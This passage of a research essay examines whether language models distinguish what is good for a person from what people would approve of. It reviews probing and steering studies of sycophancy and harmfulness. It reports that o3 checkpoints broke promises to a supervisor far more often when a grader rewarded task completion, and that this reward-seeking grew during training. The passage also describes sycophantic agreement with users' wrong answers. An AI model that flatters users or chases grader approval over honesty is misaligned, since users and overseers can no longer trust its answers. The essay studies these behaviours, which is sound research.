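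Separate results might not be decisive either. "In this country, gambling is wrong" is a natural way to describe local opinion, and a conventionalist about morality would expect it to get the same answer as a sentence about what people there think. A more informative test would describe a town that approves of a cough syrup for children only because the manufacturer has hidden that it damages their kidneys. Almost everyone would agree that the town's approval does not make the syrup good for the children.

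*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) asks models three separate questions: whether an observer should report something, whether people would report it, and whether the model itself would. This contrasts what is right with what people do, which can differ from what they approve of. For example, many people think one should report a friend's fraud but would not report it themselves.

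### Agreeing because it is true

Studies of sycophancy come closer to the crossed test because users tend to like agreement whether or not they are right. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025), a user might say that 18 − 12 is 5, or that it is 6, and then ask the model for the answer. A model that repeats the user's number agrees in both cases, but is honest only when the number is 6. The experiments used only questions that the model answered correctly without a suggested answer, so a wrong agreement was unlikely to come from an inability to answer.

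Vennemeyer and colleagues found that the directions for honest and sycophantic agreement were almost identical in the early layers of one Qwen model, with a cosine similarity of 0.99, but nearly at right angles by layer 25 (0.07). Steering along either direction changed that kind of agreement and had little effect on the other. The results were similar in other models.

The model may have no special representation of sycophancy, only one of agreement and one of truth. That would be just as useful for our purposes, because a model that separates "the user will like this" from "this is true" in arithmetic might also separate "people will approve" from "this is good for her".

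Unfortunately, the experiment depends on arithmetic having a correct answer. The study also found a separate direction for praise of the user, but it did not distinguish deserved praise from flattery, which is the important distinction for the user's welfare. A compliment may encourage a nervous student to continue, or keep her from noticing that her proof is wrong.

Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested whether a direction learned from facts also works for opinions. In their factual conversations, the model first corrects a false claim and then may give in when the user objects. In the conversations about opinions, it first stays neutral and then may adopt the user's view. They trained a probe on each kind and tested it on both:

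| Model | Trained on facts, tested on opinions | Trained on opinions, tested on opinions | Trained on opinions, tested on facts | Trained on facts, tested on facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.61 | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.91 |

The figures are AUCs. In Gemma, the probe trained on facts does almost as well on opinions as one trained on opinions, but in Llama it does only a little better than guessing. Anyone looking for a welfare direction will have to train a probe on clear cases, like toothache, and hope that it also works on disputed ones. These results suggest that this may work in one model and fail in another of similar size.

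The evidence about harm is more encouraging. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that models represent whether a request is harmful separately from whether to refuse it. Harmfulness and refusal usually go together because developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but a model can apparently keep its assessment distinct from the response it was trained to give.

### Graders and users

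Predicted approval matters most when it affects what a model does. During reinforcement learning, a *grader*, usually an automatic process, scores the model's outputs. A model that aims for high scores and one that aims to do what users or developers want will behave identically as long as the grader rewards the right things, so their behavior can't show which aim each model has.

To break the tie, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers a certain feature of computer code and users prefer its opposite. In the other copy's, the preferences are reversed. If $R$ is how often a copy's code has the feature $f$, the measure is

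$$\text{gap} = R(\text{grader prefers } f,\ \text{users prefer not-}f) - R(\text{grader prefers not-}f,\ \text{users prefer } f)$$

A positive gap means that the model favors the grader's preference. The measure works only if the two preferences conflict. When the researchers changed only one party's preference in early trials, models inferred that the other parties shared it, so a shift toward that preference could have been a response to any party's expected approval.

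They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run without safety training. In one test, the model had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and completing a task. The documents described the grader as rewarding either completion or honesty, and OpenAI's leadership as wanting the other.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewards completion | Broke it when the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
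|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

To check the method, they trained other models, each to please one known party (users, the grader or the leadership). On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified the party each model had learned to please.

The experiment shows that predicted approval can have a large effect on behavior, and that the effect can grow during training. It measures only what the models do, so it doesn't locate an internal representation. But Højmark and colleagues also cite a report by Anthropic that steering its model Claude Fable 5 against an internal representation of the grader changed the model's behavior and lowered its reward in training. Models may therefore contain and use something like an approval direction.

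Both the grader's approval and users' wishes differ from welfare. A model that follows users' wishes about their code is still guided by someone's approval. If the late version of o3 had sided with users every time, we would know whose approval guided it, but not whether it could identify a wish that was bad for the user.

### What else a probe might pick up

A probe can succeed for reasons unrelated to the property in its labels. In the simplest case, it detects a word that often accompanies that property. Liga and colleagues examined *features*, directions that a second network extracts from a model's activations, and selected those that seemed to respond to moral content. Most were responding to the word "morally". They were almost as active for a phrase like "The harvest after a season of steady rain is morally" as for phrases about theft or cruelty, and nearly inactive for moral phrases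 without that word. A welfare probe could similarly be detecting "enjoys" and "miserable".

Tsatsos tested whether probes for harmful requests have this weakness and found that they partly do. One of his sets of prompts in effect separates being harmful from sounding harmful, because it uses the same alarming words in harmless and harmful requests, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?". The probes beat a classifier that used only the text by 0.15 to 0.20 in AUC. On new prompts from other sources, the advantage fell to between 0.03 and 0.20, depending on the model. The probes also flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless requests that sounded harmful.

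Comparing a probe with chance can therefore make it look better than it is. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), a study of conflicting instructions, found a probe that predicted the outcome with 97% accuracy, but a classifier given only the type of conflict, without the model's activations, reached 80%. Results also depend on which layer the probe reads. According to *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes for truth in early layers mostly detect whether a sentence is affirmative or negative, and a direction for truth itself becomes dominant only in the middle layers.

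A model might also confuse wrongdoing with bad grammar simply because both are rare in its training data. To test this, Cho and colleagues measured how improbable each sentence was under the model. Improbability was strongly related to the model's grammar ratings but not significantly to its moral ratings. Among sentences matched for improbability, the correlation between the two ratings was still 0.40, so rarity is unlikely to explain the leak. A test of welfare would need the same control even more, because afternoons that are good for Ada but look bad are less common in writing than afternoons that are good and look good. Without that control, a probe might detect only that the events described are unusual.

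The last difficulty is that a probe may find information the model has but doesn't use. Liga and colleagues trained a classifier on the output of their ten heads to identify which standard a phrase involved, such as morality or etiquette. It was right 83% of the time, although the heads performed the same function for every standard. A classifier trained on ten random heads also scored 83%. When Liga and colleagues removed a direction associated with moral words from one layer, the preference for the better moral phrase fell by only 2% to 11% in seven of the eight models tested. The models encode the difference between moral questions and others, but this information hardly affects which phrase they prefer.

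The problem could be worse for welfare. If the activations record that Ada was hungry, alone and in pain, a probe can learn to combine these into a score for her welfare, even if the model never combines them itself. A probe that takes only a weighted sum is less able than a more complicated one to construct a concept the model lacks, but it can still compute this score.

### An experiment nobody seems to have published

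No published study appears to have run the full contrast for welfare. That would mean crossing what is good for a person with what people would approve of, finding a direction for each, and then changing those directions to see which judgments follow. It would not be especially hard to do with stories like the four afternoons. Researchers could write a few hundred for each combination, match them for length, wording and improbability, and ask the model both whether the afternoon was good for Ada and whether her daughter would approve. Then they could ablate one direction at a time:

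| What they remove | If the model evaluates welfare separately | If it uses predicted approval for both |
|---|---|---|
| Approval direction | Only answers about the daughter get worse | Both kinds of answer get worse |
| Welfare direction | Only answers about Ada get worse | Both kinds get worse, or neither does |

The results could support neither evaluation nor predicted approval, because the model might never use the information in the supposed welfare direction. They could also be mixed, since a model might use approval as one clue among several.

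A story that calls Ada miserable already contains the answer. A model could pass a test that uses such stories and still rely on predicted approval when it has only indirect evidence, such as what Ada ate, how often she spoke and what the carer wrote down. Researchers should therefore remove statements about how she feels from some of the stories and check whether the two directions remain distinct.

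They would also have to try it with real users, and the model's only information about them would be their messages. Some users will approve of advice that turns out badly for them, and somebody would have to follow the users long enough to find out which ones.
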